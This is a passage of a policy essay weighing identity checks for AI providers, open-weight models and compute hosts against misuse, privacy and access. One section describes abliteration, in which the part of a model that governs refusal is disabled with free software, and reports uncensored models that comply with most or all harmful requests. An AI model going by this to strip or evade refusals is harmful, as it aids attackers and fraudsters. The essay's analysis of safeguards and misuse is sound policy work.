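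The most common framework was ARTEX, the program behind the attacks on South Korean banks. The NCSC named five others and said none of them gave attackers a new capability. They were faster, cheaper and more thorough than a person working without them, but also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. The agency thought standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A government deciding how to spend money against AI-assisted hacking should compare KYC with standard security practice.

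Resellers and open-weight models both make misuse harder to trace. But many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them, and that company has customer records. The NCSC didn't say how many attackers used each route, so its report can't show what share of them an identity rule would cover.

### Models with their safeguards removed

An attacker who wants to avoid both identity checks and refusals can download a model that no longer refuses. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models in July with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Abliteration relies on a 2024 discovery by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request. Someone who has the model's files can disable that part using free software called Heretic.

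Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its uploader had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". But in November the same uploader still had another abliterated version on the site and claimed that it refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September, the model produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. In a separate test, a version with its safeguards removed complied with every harmful request.

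The 6,500 figure is a poor measure of misuse. Many of these models are probably variations on a few originals, and Stokel-Walker doesn't report how many people used them for attacks. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, says that removing refusals just makes a model answer questions. Plenty of people want that for harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction.

Hugging Face could ask for a passport before each model download. Some uploaders already make users accept conditions before opening the files. But the record would cover only the first person to download a copy, who could pass it to thousands of others. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, makes a more modest case for restricting the platform. He concedes that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but says offering the altered models to everyone makes it much easier.

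### How far behind the open models are

Identity checks on hosted models can protect only capabilities that downloadable models lack. Several groups have measured this gap by estimating how long ago the best closed models, which users can reach only through a provider, performed as well as today's best open-weight models.

| Measured by | What the tests covered | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
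| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, 7 on long ones |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The research group Epoch AI took its general figure from an index that combines many tests. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's hacking figure, listed on its *Open-weight models* page, is for GLM-5.3. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GLM-5.2, released in June. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

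The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found that it matched the same February model in hacking ability and was similar to a model from December 2025 in general ability.

These estimates may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or not, which would inflate their models' scores. Even so, all these estimates are under a year.

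Measuring the gap in months can also obscure a large difference in ability. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, when it tested two new closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The full CAISI assessment calls GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. So a provider's records could matter a great deal during the months when only hosted models have a new ability.

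The protection is temporary for each ability, though new hosted models keep renewing it. It also doesn't help against crimes that don't need a recent model. An open-weight model released well over a year ago could write a convincing fraudulent email. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

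Price also draws users to open models, which are much cheaper to run than closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Models small enough for a consumer graphics card lag further behind the best models, by up to a year as Epoch AI estimated in August 2025. A person who accepts that delay can run them at home without an inference provider or a compute provider.

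### Checking only the riskiest uses

If most offenders can switch to an open model, a provider may do better by checking only customers who want capabilities that open models don't yet have. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this for advanced security work.

The invented example from earlier shows the trade-off. Police found 12 offenders without a rule and 30 with one. Suppose one offender in five needs an ability that only the newest hosted models have, and the other four could switch.

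| Rule and response | Offenders found |
|---|---|
| No rule | 12 |
| Check everyone, and nobody leaves | 30 |
| Check everyone, and half of those who can switch do so | 18 |
| Check everyone, and three-quarters of those who can switch do so | 12 |
| Check only users of the newest abilities | About 16 |

Checking every customer finds more offenders as long as fewer than 60 percent of those who can switch do so. Above that, checking only customers who use the newest abilities finds more. This narrow check also bothers far fewer innocent people. If 1 percent of a billion customers used those abilities, the provider would check only 10 million people. The example assumes that offenders who need those abilities can't borrow a verified account, which makes the narrow check look better than it would be.

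A provider could also ask for identification once a customer spends more than a certain amount. This would suit resellers and app companies, whose few accounts carry a lot of traffic. An offender could avoid the check by splitting the work among many small accounts, as in Anthropic's February case, so a spending threshold would work only if the provider also looked for accounts that behave alike.

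Neither approach would help much in tracing blackmail letters or ordinary phishing. A government that chooses narrow checks should expect most petty offenders to remain as hard to find as they are now.

### Asking the companies that rent out machines

The strongest open-weight models are usually too large for a home computer, so many people who want to run one privately have to rent a machine. A know-your-customer rule for compute providers would identify the renter, but it would not produce a log of their requests to the model.

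For tracing hacking, a hosting company's customer records could be more useful than an inference provider's. An attack comes from an IP address, and the hosting company can identify who was renting the machine at that address. Investigators wouldn't have to recognise that the attacker had used AI or work out which model wrote the code. In the South Korean bank case, the police would have had an obvious reason to request the customer record from the company hosting the attacker's Hong Kong server. An American rule would cover that record only if the host was an American company or one of its resellers.

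Rental records add little to tracing fraud. Someone can write a thousand emails on a rented machine and send them from somewhere else, and nothing in the emails identifies the rented machine.

The rule would also need a lower threshold than governments have set for other purposes. The US rule of November 2026 applies only to very large customers, while an offender may need only a few chips for an afternoon. The 2024 draft had no such minimum for identity checks, but it covered many other businesses. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues called its definition "expansive" because it included proxy services, domain name services and content delivery networks. Proxies hide attackers, so there is a case for including them, but each addition brings in more companies with little connection to AI.

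Hosts abroad are the hardest to regulate. The draft would have required American companies to make their foreign resellers check customers, but it could not have required the same of foreign companies with their own machines. Allied governments could adopt the same rule, and each one that did would leave offenders fewer places to go. Offenders might still find one quickly, as the researchers posing as customers did in the shell-company experiments.

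Governments have so far paid more attention to closed models. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models, but in August it didn't yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Passports and prompts in the wrong hands

Any company that collects identity documents becomes a target for thieves. In 2025 thieves obtained images of government IDs that users of the chat platform Discord had submitted to prove their age. A thief may be able to use such an image to pass another company's check, as with the stolen South Korean registration numbers.

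Arlazarov (2026) argues in *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC* that companies should reduce the amount of sensitive data that outside parties receive or store. A provider could follow this advice and lose little ability to trace misuse. The police need only a name and a document number, so the provider could delete the passport image once the check is over. Similarly, the 2024 draft would have required cloud companies to store for two years a description, but not a copy, of any document they relied on.

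Prompts can reveal more than a passport, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and programmers paste in passwords. In November 2026 the security researcher HD Moore tested whether such text was leaking. Miller explains that Moore planted fake secrets in prompts, sent the prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use the secrets. Nobody had an honest reason to try one, so any attempt meant that somebody had read or taken the prompt. Afterwards the marketplace OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala.

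The test gives only a minimum, because it would miss a thief who read a prompt but ignored the bait or kept the secret for later. It also can't always distinguish a break-in from misuse by the provider's own staff. It doesn't show that logs caused the leaks, since the breach at Phala involved a server whose private-inference protection was off.

The longer a provider keeps logs, the more a thief can take in one breach. OpenAI normally keeps API logs for 30 days. If a government required providers to keep prompts for two years, a thief could take about 24 times as much text. The law could limit this by requiring long retention only for accounts that the provider has already flagged, or by letting the police ask providers to preserve a particular account's log. The second option would help only when investigators act quickly.

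A verified name makes a leaked prompt more harmful, because anyone who reads it knows whose illness or debt it describes. Providers could keep names and logs in separate systems run by different staff, so that a thief would have to break into both to match them. They could then join the two only for a valid legal request.

### People who can't or won't show a document

Refugees, homeless people and teenagers may have none of the documents that Anthropic accepts, and other people's documents have expired or come from a country that the identity-checking company doesn't support. If just 1 percent of a billion users couldn't pass the check, that would be 10 million people. They may also find a free chatbot especially useful, for instance to translate a letter from a landlord.

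A provider can soften the effect by keeping ordinary use open to everyone, as OpenAI does for developers who fail its check. It could also accept other evidence, such as a letter from a school or charity. But each alternative gives offenders another document to forge, and Anthropic has had trouble with fraudulent accounts that used special routes like these.

Some people have identity documents but good reasons to withhold them. A journalist investigating the police may not want a record of her questions that the police can demand. A researcher may be studying an extremist group under a false name, and a dissident may live in a country whose government can pressure the provider. South Korea's Constitutional Court had the same worry about identity checks for comment pages, and people share more private thoughts with a chatbot than on a comment page.

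Advocates of KYC can answer that a court or a prosecutor would have to approve most requests, and that banks and telephone companies already hold sensitive records on the same terms. But this safeguard depends on the quality of each country's courts, and a provider that operates in 100 countries will receive requests from some whose courts are not independent. It could refuse those requests more easily if it had never collected the names.

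A stricter rule would probably also send more customers who want to avoid a check to unofficial resellers, where they would hand their prompts to a business with no name or address.

### Proving a fact without giving a name

Cryptographers have designed credentials that let someone prove a single fact about themselves, such as being over 18, without revealing who they are. For an AI account it could work like this:

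1. A bank or passport office checks the person's documents and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone.
2. The AI provider asks the phone to prove that the owner has passed such a check.
3. The phone replies with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the provider that the phone holds a valid credential without showing the credential itself.
4. The phone also calculates a pseudonym from a secret number in the credential and the provider's name. The owner always has the same pseudonym at that provider and a different one everywhere else.

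The provider could limit each person to one account and stop banned users from coming back, because each person's pseudonym would stay the same. A thief who copied the database would not learn anyone's name. But a limit across several providers would require them to share a pseudonym for each person, which would let them combine their records on that person.

The police would get a pseudonym too. A card payment might still identify an offender, but the credential wouldn't. The usual remedy is for the phone to encrypt the owner's name so that only a designated authority can read it, and to prove that the encrypted name matches the credential. The provider stores the encrypted name, and the authority decrypts it if a court agrees.

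| What the provider keeps | Can it limit people to one account? | Can the police get a name? | What could a thief learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address and card details | Not reliably | Sometimes | Contact and payment details |
| Name and document number | Yes | Yes | The customer's identity |
| Pseudonym | Yes | Not from the credential | Which requests came from the same person |
| Pseudonym and sealed name | Yes | With the authority's help | The same, unless the thief also has the authority's key |

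The sealed name offers the best combination of privacy and tracing, provided that people trust whoever holds the key. Two or three bodies could each hold part of the key, so that no single official could open a name alone. A sealed name would work no better than a passport copy against a borrowed account. If a student rents out his phone and his credential for $50, the court will unseal only the student's name.
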